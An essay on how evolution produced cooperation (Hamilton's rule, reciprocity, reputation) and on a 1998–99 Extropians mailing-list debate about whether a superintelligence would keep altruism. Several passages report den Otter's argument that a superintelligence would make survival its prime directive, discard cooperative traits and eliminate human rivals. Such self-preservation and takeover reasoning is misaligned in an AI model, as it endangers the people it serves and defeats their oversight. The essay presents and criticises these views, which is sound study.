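# Would a superintelligence keep human altruism and cooperation? The argument that they are vestigial, and the replies

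## Why natural selection made humans cooperative

In July 1999 den Otter, a writer on the mailing list of the Extropians (a transhumanist movement of the 1990s), argued that humans evolved altruism, bonding and honour because they are weak and have to cooperate. He thought a superintelligence, a mind far better than the best humans at practically every kind of thinking, would have no use for such traits and would shed them as vestigial handicaps. More (1999) quoted and answered the post in *Re: IA vs. AI*.

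The argument that human altruism and cooperation are vestigial is partly a claim about biology, and biologists have a fairly precise account of how such traits evolve. Starting in the 1960s, they derived short inequalities for when natural selection favours individuals that help others to their own detriment. These inequalities are a good starting point for asking whether a very different kind of mind would be cooperative, because they show what human cooperativeness depended on.

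The word "altruism" has different uses in different fields, and Caleiro (2021), in *Altruism*, sorts them under separate headings for biologists, social psychologists, game theorists and moral philosophers. Biological altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's reproductive success and raises another's, whatever the motive. For example, a bird that gives an alarm call makes its neighbours safer but makes itself slightly easier for the predator to find. Psychological altruism, which is what most people mean by the word, is caring about another's good for its own sake. Someone who sends money to strangers out of concern for them, and has no fewer children as a result, is an altruist only in the psychological sense.

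Cooperation, by contrast, means acting so that others benefit, as part of an arrangement that also benefits the actor. It doesn't require concern for the others. Sandberg (1997) made this point in *Re: Understanding Extropian Principles*, two years before den Otter's post, writing that altruistic behavior can rest on ultimately selfish motives, at least in some circumstances.

### The donation game

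The donation game is a very simple model of the evolutionary puzzle. One individual can give up an amount of fitness (reproductive success), c, so that another gains a larger amount, b. Nowak (2006), in *Five rules for the evolution of cooperation*, calls anyone who makes this sacrifice a cooperator, even if they get nothing in return, and anyone who never makes it a defector. He adds that reproduction can be genetic or cultural. The model would therefore also cover artificial systems if people copied the successful ones and dropped the rest.

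Suppose b is 3, c is 1, and two strangers meet once, each with a chance to help the other. The general payoffs come from Nowak's supplementary text, and the numbers follow from them.

| Payoff to the first stranger | The other helps | The other does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Does not help | b = 3 | 0 |

Each stranger ends up with 1 more by withholding help than by helping, whatever the other does, because helping takes 1 from the helper. But if both withhold help, each gets 0, whereas each would get 2 if both helped. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

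The same thing happens in a whole population. If half of a large, well-mixed population helps, everybody receives 1.5 on average from the individuals they meet. Helping takes 1 from each helper, leaving 0.5, while defectors keep all 1.5. Defectors therefore leave more offspring, and their share grows. The gap between the two types stays at 1 however few helpers remain, so defectors keep spreading until no helpers are left. Selection thus lowers average fitness, from 2 when everyone helps to 1 when half do and 0 when nobody does. This is why, as Nowak puts it, cooperation needs some further mechanism before it can establish itself.

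He counts five such mechanisms. All five violate the assumption of good mixing, under which a helper's benefits go to helpers and defectors alike.

### Relatives

Hamilton's answer concerned families. In Hamilton (1964), *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, the trick is to follow a gene through all the bodies that carry it. A gene that makes its bearer help a relative costs that bearer c. But the relative may carry a copy of the same gene, inherited from a common ancestor, and the coefficient of relationship, r, measures how likely that is: 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings, 1/8 for first cousins. The gene therefore loses c through the helper and gains r times b, on average, through the relative. It spreads when

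rb > c.

This is Hamilton's rule. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping a full sibling satisfies the rule (1.5 is more than 1), but helping a half-sibling (0.75) or a cousin (0.375) does not. Helping a cousin satisfies it only if the benefit is more than eight times the cost. Hamilton wrote that in the world of his model, nobody would die for one other person, but anybody would die to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers, or eight first cousins.

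Older models already allowed for parental care, since fitness was measured by number of offspring. Hamilton saw that offspring are not very special genetically, because a full sibling is just as closely related.

The rule also covers taking from relatives. Siblings in the model take from one another whenever the taker can use at least half of what it takes, and for half-siblings a quarter is enough. The theory therefore explains why selection favours a good deal of selfishness as well as some generosity, and relatedness sets the limits of both.

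An animal that has finished breeding is the extreme case. It has no further offspring to lose, so c is zero and selection can favour helping neighbours that are only faintly related to it. Hamilton's second paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), reports a study by Blest of moths at this stage. A camouflaged moth that lives on endangers its neighbours, because a predator that finds it learns what to look for. If the moth has warning colours, its survival protects them, because a predator that tries it learns to leave the rest alone. Blest found that camouflaged moths died sooner after breeding than those with warning colours, as the theory predicts, and some seemed to burn up their last reserves in random flight.

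Kin selection can work even when animals do not recognise their kin. If members of a species stay close to where they were born, most of their neighbours are relatives, so helping whoever is nearby usually helps kin. Hamilton expected altruistic traits to be most developed in such species, though he considered this only a rough indication. He also acknowledged that his model describes organisms that breed once, holds well only when selection is slow, and does not apply to brand-new mutations.

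### Partners who meet again

Kinship cannot explain help between unrelated individuals, let alone between species. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, Trivers (1971) proposed that helping can benefit the helper if the recipient returns the help later, and he showed how selection can act against cheats who don't return it. He applied the model to cleaning symbioses (in which one animal picks parasites off another), the warning cries of birds and human reciprocity. Hamilton had explained the warning cries by kinship, so we can't tell from a helpful act alone which mechanism produced it.

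The name "reciprocal altruism" is slightly misleading. An animal that gets back more than it gave has lost nothing over its lifetime, so its behavior is cooperation under the definitions above.

Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, put the idea into a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each encounter there is a probability w that the same two individuals will meet again. The strategy that won Axelrod's two computer tournaments was tit-for-tat, which helps in the first round and from then on copies whatever the other player did last. To see when it holds its own, compare two sums:

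- Two tit-for-tat players help each other in every round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), so each earns (b − c)/(1 − w).
- A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player collects b in the first round and nothing afterwards.

Cooperating earns more than defecting when w > c/b. This is the condition for direct reciprocity, in which individuals help those they are likely to meet again and who can return the help. With b = 3 and c = 1, w must exceed 1/3. At w = 0.9, partners expect ten rounds and earn 20 each, while a defector earns 3. At w = 0.2, they expect only 1.25 rounds and earn 2.5 each, less than the defector's 3.

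Strictly, this shows only whether a population of tit-for-tat players can keep defectors out. It is harder for tit-for-tat to become established. In a population split evenly between the two types, a tit-for-tat player also loses 1 every time it first meets a defector, so with these numbers it needs w above 1/2 to do better than defectors. Nowak rightly calls such conditions slightly more stringent, but the difference matters for how cooperation could start among agents that do not already practise it.

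Cooperation breaks down if both players know which encounter will be their last. Neither has a reason to help in that encounter, because the other will have no later chance to respond. Helping in the round before therefore can't influence the last one, so neither helps there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Axelrod and Hamilton concluded that constant defection is then the only stable strategy, so they gave their model an uncertain ending.

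Mistakes also cause trouble, because one accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players sets off a long run of retaliation. A more forgiving variant, which Nowak calls generous tit-for-tat, still helps after the other player defects with a probability of 1 − c/b. For b = 3 and c = 1, it forgives two defections in three on average. Selection can therefore favour some forgiveness even in a model that doesn't include feelings.

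There is good evidence that some animals keep track of which neighbours have helped them. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment in which Krams and colleagues gave 32 pairs of flycatchers, small birds that attack owls in groups, a choice of which neighbours to help. Thirty pairs attacked the owl near the neighbours who had helped them earlier, two stayed at their nests, and none helped the neighbours who had not helped them.

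### Reputation and groups

People also help strangers they will never see again. Indirect reciprocity explains some of this, because third parties who have seen or heard of the good deed repay the helper. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to money, with reputation as the currency.

In his model, a cooperator helps another individual unless it knows that individual is a defector, and q is the probability that it knows. In a group of cooperators, each earns b − c. A defector in that group gets help only from those who don't know its record, so it earns b(1 − q). Cooperation therefore holds when q > c/b. If b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is again 1/3. A cooperator then earns 2, while a defector earns 2.4 if one individual in five knows its record and 1.5 if half of them do.

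Indirect reciprocity is mentally demanding because individuals have to remember their own dealings, keep track of everyone else's, and have language to pass on gossip. Nowak thinks that selection for indirect reciprocity played a decisive part in the evolution of human intelligence, though he offers this as a presumption. If he is right, human intelligence and human cooperation evolved together, which makes it harder to argue that cooperation merely made up for a lack of intelligence.

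Selection may also act between groups. Defectors outbreed cooperators inside any mixed group, but a group of cooperators grows faster than a group of defectors. In the simple model that Nowak describes, a group that reaches its maximum size can split in two, and another group then dies out to make room. Cooperation can evolve when b/c > 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum size of a group and m is the number of groups, so it evolves more easily when groups are small and numerous. If b/c is 3, for example, cooperation can evolve in ten groups of at most 15 members but not in ten groups of at most 30. The inequality holds only where selection is weak and groups rarely split. Nowak acknowledges that group selection has been controversial among biologists. In his fifth mechanism, network reciprocity, cooperators form clusters and interact mainly with each other. This works when b/c exceeds the average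 number of neighbours.

### Why a trait evolved and what its bearer wants

Biologists use r, w and q to explain why helpful individuals left more descendants, but these quantities need not figure in anything the individuals think or want. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides called organisms "adaptation-executers rather than … fitness-maximizers". Yudkowsky (2002) quoted this line in *Re: Psych/Philo* and applied it to altruism. Altruism may have evolved because it contributed to fitness, he wrote, but it does not follow that the human mind holds it as a subgoal of reproduction.

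Selection gave gulls a few dispositions that, in the places where gulls live, mostly spread their genes. Hamilton's second paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, draws on Tinbergen's observations of herring gulls, which will brood very crude imitation eggs as long as certain features of shape and colour are right. A gull that was working out how to spread its genes would not sit on a dummy. But eggs stay in the nest, so a gull that sits on any egg-like thing it finds there will nearly always be sitting on its own. Gulls are choosier about chicks, which can wander. They accept strange chicks in the first two or three days after hatching and drive them off by the end of the first week.

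Biologists use this distinction in current research. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity and generalized reciprocity decision rules* (2023), a study of reindeer that suckle one another's calves, separates the fitness benefits that let helping evolve from the rule that an animal follows. The rule can be as loose as "help anyone if someone has helped you".

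Feelings drive much of human cooperation. Trivers explained friendship, gratitude, sympathy, trust and parts of guilt as adaptations that regulate the exchange of favours, along with dislike, suspicion, moralistic anger and some forms of hypocrisy. People feel gratitude without estimating future meetings, and parents love their children without calculating gene copies. Hamilton worded the general principle in his second paper with the same caution, writing that individuals "will *seem* to value" their neighbours' fitness according to how closely they are related (emphasis added).

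Philosophers would say that the child's welfare is a final goal for the parent, meaning that the parent wants it for its own sake. An agent has an instrumental goal only because it serves a final goal, and drops it on learning that it no longer does. Parents do not love their children as a means to reproductive success, so learning that the love no longer increased that success would give them no reason to stop.

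### Two meanings of "vestigial"

Biologists call a trait vestigial when it has lost the function for which selection favoured it. Such a trait may still have other uses. An ostrich's wings are vestigial as organs of flight, but ostriches still use them in courtship displays.

Den Otter makes two claims in calling altruism and the other traits vestigial handicaps. A vestigial trait no longer serves its evolved function. A handicap leaves its bearer worse off, and so gives the bearer reason to be rid of it. Either claim can be true without the other, because the first is about the trait's past and the second is about what its bearer wants.

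Parental love for an unrelated adopted child does nothing, through that child, for the parent's genes, so in this case it no longer serves its evolved function. Adoptive parents do not regard this as a fault to correct. (Emperor penguins that have lost a chick are also said to be passionate foster parents, an anomaly that Hamilton noted against his own theory.) By contrast, some forms of hypocrisy are adaptations, if Trivers is right, and may still serve their function, yet a person can have excellent reasons for wanting to be free of them.

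Den Otter's second claim follows from his first only with a further premise about what a superintelligence would want, and biology does not supply one. Biology does bear on his account of where altruism came from, which is about half right. Weakness is not a term in any of the inequalities, but it affects b, because help is worth more to a creature that needs it. If nobody could benefit a creature, b would be zero, and even the certainty of future meetings would not make it worthwhile for that creature to help others to win their goodwill. Kin selection does not require the helper to need anything from others. A parent far stronger than everything around it can still satisfy rb > c, because the parent benefits through the child's own reproduction and the child never has to return the help.

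The mechanisms therefore relied on circumstances that another kind of mind might not share:

- **Kinship:** the one who benefits is likely to carry copies of the helper's genes.
- **Repeated meetings:** the parties will probably deal with each other again, and neither knows which time will be the last.
- **Reputation:** others find out how an individual has behaved, and treat it accordingly.
- **Rough parity of power:** each side can give help that is worth more to the other than it costs to give, and each would feel the loss if the other stopped.

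## The debate on the Extropians list, 1998 to 1999

Den Otter's post of July 1999 came about a year into an argument he was having with other members of the Extropians' email list. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) describes the Extropians as futurists centred in California who wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments in the process. A good deal of early discussion about superintelligence took place on their list. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the Singularity there with Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who had popularized the idea. The Singularity is the point at which minds smarter than humans appear and the future becomes very hard to foresee.

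Max More, a philosopher and the president of the Extropy Institute, disagreed with den Otter from the start, and so did Peter McCluskey, another member. Den Otter's most persistent opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, who would later co-found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nick Bostrom, who was at the London School of Economics and would later write *Superintelligence*, argued mainly with Yudkowsky. They all wrote as though superintelligence was on its way. They called it "SI" for short, and called such a mind a "Power", a word from one of Vinge's novels. Den Otter hoped to become a Power himself by uploading, which means copying or transferring a human mind into a computer.

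### Whether a superintelligence needs anyone

On 9 August 1998 members were discussing whether the rich would share the technologies that might make people more than human. One had pointed out that wealth tends to spread, since the poor of the 1990s were richer than the royalty of earlier ages. Den Otter thought that superintelligence was a different kind of good from phones and cars. A powerful businessman needs other people to make and buy his products, and a dictator needs people to keep the country running, but a superintelligence, he wrote, "needs NO-ONE". He could not imagine why it would share its power with creatures it would see as so primitive. People would not raise ants or dogs to rule the world as their equals, he argued. He also admitted that people could only guess at such a mind's motives.

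The comparison with ants is a reason to expect neglect rather than attack, because people don't promote ants but don't set out to exterminate them all either. Den Otter needed a further argument to show that a superintelligence would treat other minds as rivals.

More replied the same day that den Otter was assuming superintelligence would come all at once, with whoever had it pulling far ahead of everyone else. More didn't expect that. He expected superintelligences to still specialize and divide labour rather than each do everything alone. He thought some would want to help humans upgrade, since that would add minds with different points of view and interests. He gave the example of oil companies that were building hospitals in central Africa, although by den Otter's reasoning such powerful businesses had no need to benefit the poor. More added that he expected to be one of the first superintelligences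 and intended to uplift others.

Den Otter answered on 10 August that companies build hospitals for public relations, which matters to them because nobody yet has the power to do whatever they want and get away with it. This is close to Nowak's indirect reciprocity, which gives a company no reason to help once other people can no longer withhold anything from it. Den Otter agreed that specialization would continue, but said that parts of the being itself would do the specialized work. On 1 November, den Otter described a "Jupiter Brain", a computer on the scale of a planet, as "an army of philosophers, soldiers, scientists, artists and workers" in a single being.

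In the August post he also considered what outsiders could offer a superintelligence. He thought of two benefits, entertainment and extra computing power for problems that might threaten it, such as the end of the universe. He argued that it could supply both for itself by growing more brain, and that it would have plenty of time because it would be practically immortal. Outsiders also carried the risk that another powerful mind would attack it, and he expected a being with an eternity to lose to be very careful about that. He attributed the wish for company to humans being social apes. Even so, he gave a roughly 33% chance that some superintelligences would want to help humans upgrade, and he thought it reasonable to assume that they were equally likely to be indifferent, evil or benevolent.

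But parts of a mind use that mind's resources, so it matters how much it would have to give others to do the same work. Den Otter did not compare the two amounts, and More did not say what humans could offer that would be worth that much.

### Whether a small lead is enough

In den Otter's scenario, the superintelligence had to win quickly. He had written that a head start of minutes or even seconds could decide everything, because such a mind could think, and therefore strike, much faster than the disorganized masses.

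McCluskey predicted on 14 August that the first superintelligence would think more slowly than the best humans, because people would upload somebody or create an artificial mind as soon as they knew how, without waiting for computers that could run it fast. McCluskey also argued that people had plenty of experience with small differences in speed of thought, and none of it suggested that faster thinkers could conquer everyone else, though they might manipulate them. Attempting world conquest would also be very dangerous, because it would unite billions of minds against the superintelligence, and because the superintelligence could not quickly rule out that some civilization elsewhere in the universe habitually exterminated malevolent minds.

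Den Otter replied that superior intelligence mattered more than speed, especially when combined with nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things atom by atom. The superintelligence could use it to add to its own hardware without outside help, and most people would never realize what was happening to them. McCluskey had suggested that such a powerful mind could make itself safe just by hindering other people's research. Den Otter thought that, with competitors close behind, it wouldn't have time to be gentle, and that it is easier to destroy than to subdue.

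McCluskey quoted these lines on 20 August and found them inconsistent. He argued that competitors could not catch up with a superintelligence that thought thousands of times faster than they did, even if it left them alone, and that sabotaging a few key machines in research labs must be easier than destroying much of civilization. This is a good objection, because den Otter's argument needs a superintelligence that is weak enough to have reason to fear others but strong enough to wipe them out safely. It may meet both conditions only briefly, if at all. Some of McCluskey's supporting evidence is out of date (he noted that computers were still much worse than people at Go), but this objection doesn't depend on it.

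In the same exchange, den Otter introduced an idea that he developed the next summer. He could not see why humanity's "ancient, reproduction-driven and hormone-controlled motivations" would not become obsolete as quickly as the biological body. McCluskey disagreed about uploads. He saw no obvious force that would change an upload's motives, except perhaps gradual evolution, and he thought its desire to preserve its own identity would discourage it from changing them. He found it hard to generalize about other kinds of superintelligence, since so much would depend on how and why people created them.

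### Whether intelligence brings good motives

In December 1998, Bostrom and Yudkowsky debated what would motivate a superintelligence. Yudkowsky had argued that if something really is the moral thing to do, superintelligences will follow the same reasoning and do it. In a reply that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted on 6 December, Bostrom said he was not at all certain of this. He noted that some very intelligent humans are very wicked, and he saw no threshold of intelligence above which that becomes impossible. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognize good and bad, but he considered its motivation to act on that knowledge a separate question. He therefore thought people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences, along with a moral system that valued human survival.

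Yudkowsky called this exactly the wrong answer. If people told an AI to value human survival but defined "human" too rigidly, he argued, it might keep everyone alive for trillions of years and forbid them to upload, or even to relieve their boredom, because that would change them too much. As an AI improved itself, any errors in its initial values would either cancel out or build up, and nobody could predict which. He wanted people to program the AI to seek correct answers rather than a particular set of answers, though he admitted he could only hope it would converge on the correct ones.

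Bostrom (1998) answered the next day that a superintelligence could work out for itself what people meant by words like "good" and "right", and how they intended to apply them. He argued that people therefore had to settle on a moral system that placed great value on human survival and give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He suggested safeguards, such as a clause that would let humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if they got it wrong, Bostrom replied, "Then possibly we're fucked."

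Bostrom returned to the worry about rigid definitions on 28 February 1999, and proposed giving the superintelligence a desire to interpret all its values as its creators had intended. Another member, Billy Brown, was more worried about AIs at or only somewhat above the human level, where a set of moral principles would not settle how the AI would behave. Bostrom's proposal reduces the number of things people have to specify correctly, but they would still have to give the machine that one desire before it was clever enough to work out what they meant by it.

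By then the two were also arguing about whether an AI needs goals at all. On 25 February Yudkowsky described human emotions as a "legacy system". Earlier in evolution, he wrote, emotions were the entire mind, so they still contain everything needed to run a primitive one: instincts, intuitions and reflexes as well as desires. When people get angry with someone, for example, they acquire a goal of hitting him and their opinion of him also changes. Yudkowsky did not think that an AI needed any of this, or that it needed initial goals. It could reason about its choices as it reasoned about anything else. Any goals that people gave it would shift as it became more intelligent, if only very slightly.

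Bostrom replied on 27 February that goals and emotions are different, and that an intelligent agent needs goals but not emotions. He argued that intelligent behaviour is smart, purposeful action, so an intelligent agent must be trying to bring about some outcome. His example was a shrewd military commander who feels no emotion yet still wants to defeat the enemy. He called final goals "fundamental values".

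The distinction matters for den Otter's argument because, if Bostrom is right, a mind could lack gratitude, sympathy and all the other evolved feelings that make humans cooperative, and still have the welfare of others as a final goal.

Bostrom argued on 1 March that it would also be likely to keep that goal, because agents do not deliberately change their fundamental values, and change their other values by reference to the fundamental ones. He allowed one exception, involving the scanning of minds. Yudkowsky objected that people switch fundamental values every time they change religion, and that he himself had gone from "eat and sleep and survive" to "serve humanity", then to bringing about the Singularity, and finally to "do what is right". Bostrom replied that values can change without a rational choice, as they do at puberty, and that the values people profess are often more like official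 policies than the forces that really drive them. He added that "do what is right" is nearly empty, since it hardly differs from "do the best thing to do".

Yudkowsky answered on 2 March that it was not empty in his own case, because he would stop working towards the Singularity if he came to think it was wrong. He also doubted that any part of a mind both stays constant and has the highest priority. He gave the example of a New Age believer who becomes an agnostic, and Bostrom replied the next day that faith in the healing power of crystals is a mistaken factual opinion, not a value.

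Yudkowsky and Bostrom also disagreed about where selfish AIs might come from. Yudkowsky asked who would be dumb enough to create an AI that wanted to survive, reproduce and compete with its own children. Bostrom suspected that many people would, and said that such a mindset could evolve unintended as long as AIs varied in ways that their successors inherited. His argument applies the logic of the donation game to machines. If selfish minds leave more copies, selfishness can spread without any mind reasoning its way to it. Selection could also work in people's favour, and Hanson and Mortensen each made proposals for selecting or evolving AIs that cooperate.

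### The "vestigal handicaps" post

In July 1999 den Otter and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether people should try to develop AI or uploading first. Den Otter thought it reckless to create a superintelligence and hope it would be kind. Yudkowsky told him that he was staking an awful lot on the selfishness of superintelligences. Den Otter's answer on 27 July contained the phrase "vestigal handicaps" (his spelling), and it survives because Yudkowsky and More quoted it in their replies.

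Den Otter wrote that humans would be so slow, predictable and messy compared with even an early superintelligence that it was hard to imagine it bothering to help them. It would either lack their evolutionary baggage from the start or be able to modify it at will. The cooperative traits that evolution had given "tribal monkey-men" would be useless to a near-omnipotent and fully self-contained mind. Once it had shed those traits, it would turn on humans, who would be like annoying microbes that could "spawn competition". Presumably he meant that people who had made one superintelligence could make another. Competitors would threaten it and reduce its control over resources, so it would bring everything under its control or die trying.

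The evolutionary part of the post removes one reason to expect a superintelligence to be kind, but the argument that it would be hostile depends on the claims about competition.

More criticized those claims on 28 July. He wrote that by the same reasoning, people should keep children uneducated, since educated children will compete with them. He argued that den Otter was wrongly treating the economy as zero-sum, with every gain to others a loss to those who already had power. More would welcome the rise of Africa as a massive contribution to the world's output of ideas, goods and services. In the same way, humans who became uploads would give a superintelligence more people to trade with. He conceded that den Otter's conclusion might follow for an omnipotent being, but he considered omnipotence a fantasy best left to religions.

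On 1 August den Otter replied with a simple scoring of what other minds are worth to a superintelligence:

- **Zero:** A being that can expand and modify itself at will does not need peers. When it meets an obstacle it can manufacture more computing modules or try out new ways of thinking. It would drop the urge for company, or create a "mind child" if it ever wanted some.
- **Minus one:** Other superintelligences might have goals that include harming it, and they would use up resources that it could otherwise have had.

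He argued that a rational being always seeks a positive value, so it would try to limit the number of its potential competitors. He said it would not have to be omnipotent for this to hold, only very powerful. Cooperation, in his view, was "by definition" for the weak and limited.

Defining cooperation as something for limited beings does not help him, because if "limited" covers every being that is less than omnipotent, his superintelligence is limited too, and cooperation is also for it. The scoring also leaves out what it would take to get rid of the competitors, a point McCluskey had raised the year before. The mind child would be another potential competitor unless its creator could be sure of controlling it.

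### Yudkowsky's altruism without feelings

Yudkowsky, by contrast, accepted most of den Otter's description. On the same day he replied "No argument here" to the passage about a self-sufficient mind with no need for peers. The passage about loneliness also sounded right to him. On 28 July he had already agreed that superintelligences would have none of the emotions that make humans cooperate, and that humans would be like bugs to them.

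Yudkowsky disputed that selfishness would remain once the evolved emotions had gone. In that earlier post, he wrote that bonding, honour and love would go but altruism would stay, because it is the default state of intelligence. He argued that selfishness is the more complex emotion and "takes *work*". A selfish agent needs a model of the world in which one individual counts for more than all the others, and he had never heard a rational reason for such a model. Seeking power made sense to him only as a means to some greater goal.

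But Yudkowsky explained that by altruism he meant doing what is right and acting on truth, not working for the benefit of others. Den Otter replied that this was common sense and not altruism, at least according to his dictionary, and he was right about the word. A mind like the one Yudkowsky described would be a psychological altruist only if it turned out to be true that the good of others matters. The argument from symmetry has a similar gap, since a mind that cares about nobody also treats everyone equally.

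This may be why Yudkowsky could call altruism the default and still put the probability of benevolent superintelligences at only 50%. He wrote that the reasoning and evidence conflicted so much that one might as well flip a coin. He was especially puzzled by the absence of any sign of superintelligences from elsewhere. Some visible galaxies are so old that they have almost burned out, so a superintelligence that was hungry for resources should have reached Earth and consumed it long ago, and one that was kind to less advanced species should have sent help. Den Otter suggested that intelligent life might be extremely rare and humans the first, which would explain the absence but give no evidence of what superintelligences are like. He put the probability of benevolence much lower than 50%, on the assumption that superintelligences would act on reason.

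Yudkowsky also put three questions to den Otter, who answered them on 1 August:

- **Why is selfishness, an emotion that the brain implements in its limbic system, any less arbitrary than honour?** Den Otter said that selfishness might be arbitrary, but it keeps its owner alive. Honour often leads to forms of altruism that end in suffering and death.
- **Yudkowsky said that he knew how to program altruism into an AI. How would den Otter program selfishness?** By making survival its prime directive.
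- **What made den Otter think he knew what rationality really is?** Den Otter turned the question back on Yudkowsky, concluded that the answer was unknowable, and said that he would look for eternal bliss until something better came along.

In his next reply, in a passage den Otter quoted on 5 August, Yudkowsky disputed the claim that survival is the prerequisite for everything else. He wrote that survival is a useful step towards most goals but not all of them. Someone who wants to maximize the sum of human pleasure, for example, may have good reason to die for that goal. Yudkowsky argued that den Otter had gone from "most goals" to "all goals", then treated survival as an end in itself, then as the only possible end, and finally called everything else irrational. In the terms used earlier, he was accusing den Otter of mistaking a common instrumental goal for a final one.

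Den Otter answered that everybody is really a hedonist. He argued that people pursue goals because success gives them pleasure, which a dead person can't feel. Yudkowsky had already addressed this by saying that his goal was for his accomplishments to happen, whether or not he saw them. Similarly, parents who buy life insurance want their children to have money after the parents have died and can't enjoy it.

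Even if den Otter is right about people, it isn't clear why a machine would be a hedonist too. In a line that Yudkowsky quoted on 15 September, den Otter called emotions the only meaning of life but granted that they might be "arbitrary evolved adaptations". If they are, pleasure has the same kind of origin as altruism, and that origin cannot be a reason to keep one and discard the other. Yudkowsky said that den Otter had got through most of the logic and stopped halfway, and asked why a superintelligence would drop all its emotions except selfishness. Den Otter replied, in a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 18 September, that it might modify its emotions rather than drop them all, but would have to keep self-preservation because one has to be alive to do things.

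Yudkowsky's alternative also has a weak point. He thought that a mind could make choices without any initial goals, as long as it saw some chance that some options were better than others. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 99% chance that nothing matters. If nothing matters, all its options are equally good, so it should choose based on the 1% chance that something does. But this works only if the AI has some idea which option would be better in that case. Yudkowsky believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would find out. On 25 March, in an exchange about whom to trust with such power, he had written that minds with enough superintelligence would arrive at the same truth whatever ideas they started with. He later came to think he had been wrong to believe that superintelligences would inevitably be benevolent.

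### Den Otter's argument step by step

Den Otter never set out his argument in order. Put together from his posts, it runs roughly like this:

1. Humans evolved altruism, bonding and honour because they were weak and had to cooperate.
2. A superintelligence is self-sufficient, so it does not have to cooperate.
3. It either lacks the motives that evolution gave humans or can edit them.
4. Other minds cost it more than they yield, because they compete for resources and may attack.
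5. A rational agent puts its own survival and pleasure first.
6. Therefore a rational superintelligence sheds whatever cooperative traits it has and removes its rivals.

The fifth premise is easy to miss because den Otter usually wrote as though it were part of the meaning of "rational", but his conclusion does not follow without it. Suppose a self-sufficient mind could edit its motives and wanted humans to flourish for their own sake. It would have no reason to remove that wish, and it would not regard what it gave up to help them as a loss.

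His opponents attacked different parts of the argument, and each of them agreed with him about something:

| | What he disputed | Where he agreed with den Otter |
|---|---|---|
| More | That a superintelligence is self-sufficient, and that other minds cost it more than they yield | Some superintelligences might want to wipe humans out, so people should face them from a position of strength |
| McCluskey | That the first superintelligence would be self-sufficient, that removing rivals is safer than living with them, and that an upload would edit its motives | Evolutionary forces might gradually change motives |
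| Yudkowsky | That rational agents put themselves first | A superintelligence would not need peers and would lack human feelings |
| Bostrom | By implication, that reason could lead a mind with other final goals to selfishness | High intelligence does not guarantee kindness |

None of them disputed the first premise in these exchanges, although kin selection does not depend on the helper's weakness.

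Den Otter conceded much of the fifth premise. In his post of 5 August he wrote that all ultimate goals are arbitrary and that selfishness is neither more nor less sane than any other goal, though he still recommended it as the most practical choice. But if ultimate goals are arbitrary, an altruistic superintelligence would not be making a mistake, and its rationality is no reason to expect it to change. That leaves only a prediction about which goals such minds will have, which depends on how those minds come about, as McCluskey had said.

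In March 2000 den Otter restated the argument more carefully. He wrote that altruism is a compromise that weak, mortal and interdependent creatures make out of necessity, and that it becomes redundant once a self-sufficient mind can "safely eliminate all competition". The word "safely" addresses part of McCluskey's objection, but it also narrows the argument, which no longer applies to a superintelligence that has equals.

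### Uploading first or AI first

The two sides wanted people to do quite different things. Den Otter regarded any Power other than himself as an unacceptable threat. In March 1999 he wrote that a rational person would delay the Singularity at almost any cost until he could become superintelligent himself. He planned to develop uploading and other ways of enhancing human intelligence, and then to upload everyone in the project at the same moment. On 24 July he wrote that people should meanwhile strongly discourage attempts to make conscious machines.

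Yudkowsky thought that there was no time for this. On 23 July he estimated that nanotechnology would become possible in 2015, AI beyond the human level in 2020 and uploading in 2040, with uploading available to the average person by 2060. He expected nanotechnology to lead to a war that might kill everybody. By his reckoning, den Otter would have to prevent that war for 45 years, hold back AI for 40 and keep everyone from uploading early for 20. Den Otter replied that he needed only the first wave of uploads, so he would have to prevent war for 25 years and hold back AI for 20. He added that people could hide from nanotechnology or escape into space, but could not hide from a superhuman AI. Neither nanotechnology nor superhuman AI arrived by the dates Yudkowsky had given.

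Yudkowsky compared the odds from den Otter's own point of view. He estimated that, on extremely optimistic assumptions, den Otter had a 1% chance of being among the first six people to upload, and that, on extremely pessimistic ones, there was a 10% chance that AIs would be benevolent. He concluded that working on AI was ten times better. Den Otter replied on 27 July that the group could just as well number 600 or 6,000, and that nobody would willingly get into a machine that killed its users 90% of the time. He put the chances of survival under his plan at better than 10% for everyone, and at up to 50% for those who took part.

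Yudkowsky also denied that uploading would preserve anything that den Otter valued. He argued that an uploaded human would be as free as an AI to edit its motives, and that human minds are messier and not built for such changes. He wrote that he would sooner trust an AI than an upload, even an upload of himself. This is a fair objection to the hope that uploads will stay kind because they used to be human. It did not trouble den Otter much, because he expected to change beyond recognition and cared mainly that his own consciousness should continue.

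Max More preferred improving human minds to building independent AIs. Like den Otter, he wanted to become something better himself, not be replaced by it, though he hoped to bring others along. Bostrom did not choose between the two routes in these posts. He wanted people to take as many precautions as they had time for, and to think through what could go wrong before they built a superintelligence, so that he and everyone else would be able "to survive and to upload". Yudkowsky would have opposed building in a preference for human survival. He said he would move against anyone who advocated human survival whatever the consequences, as he would against anyone who advocated human extinction.

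Den Otter's plan also required much of the cooperation that he expected superintelligences to discard. Everyone in the project would have a strong reason to upload early and overpower the rest, and he proposed a security system to stop anyone from "ascending on the sly". No security system would constrain them after the upload. Axelrod and Hamilton had shown that cooperation between selfish partners unravels when they know which meeting will be the last, and uploading looks very much like a last meeting if the winner can then do without everybody else.

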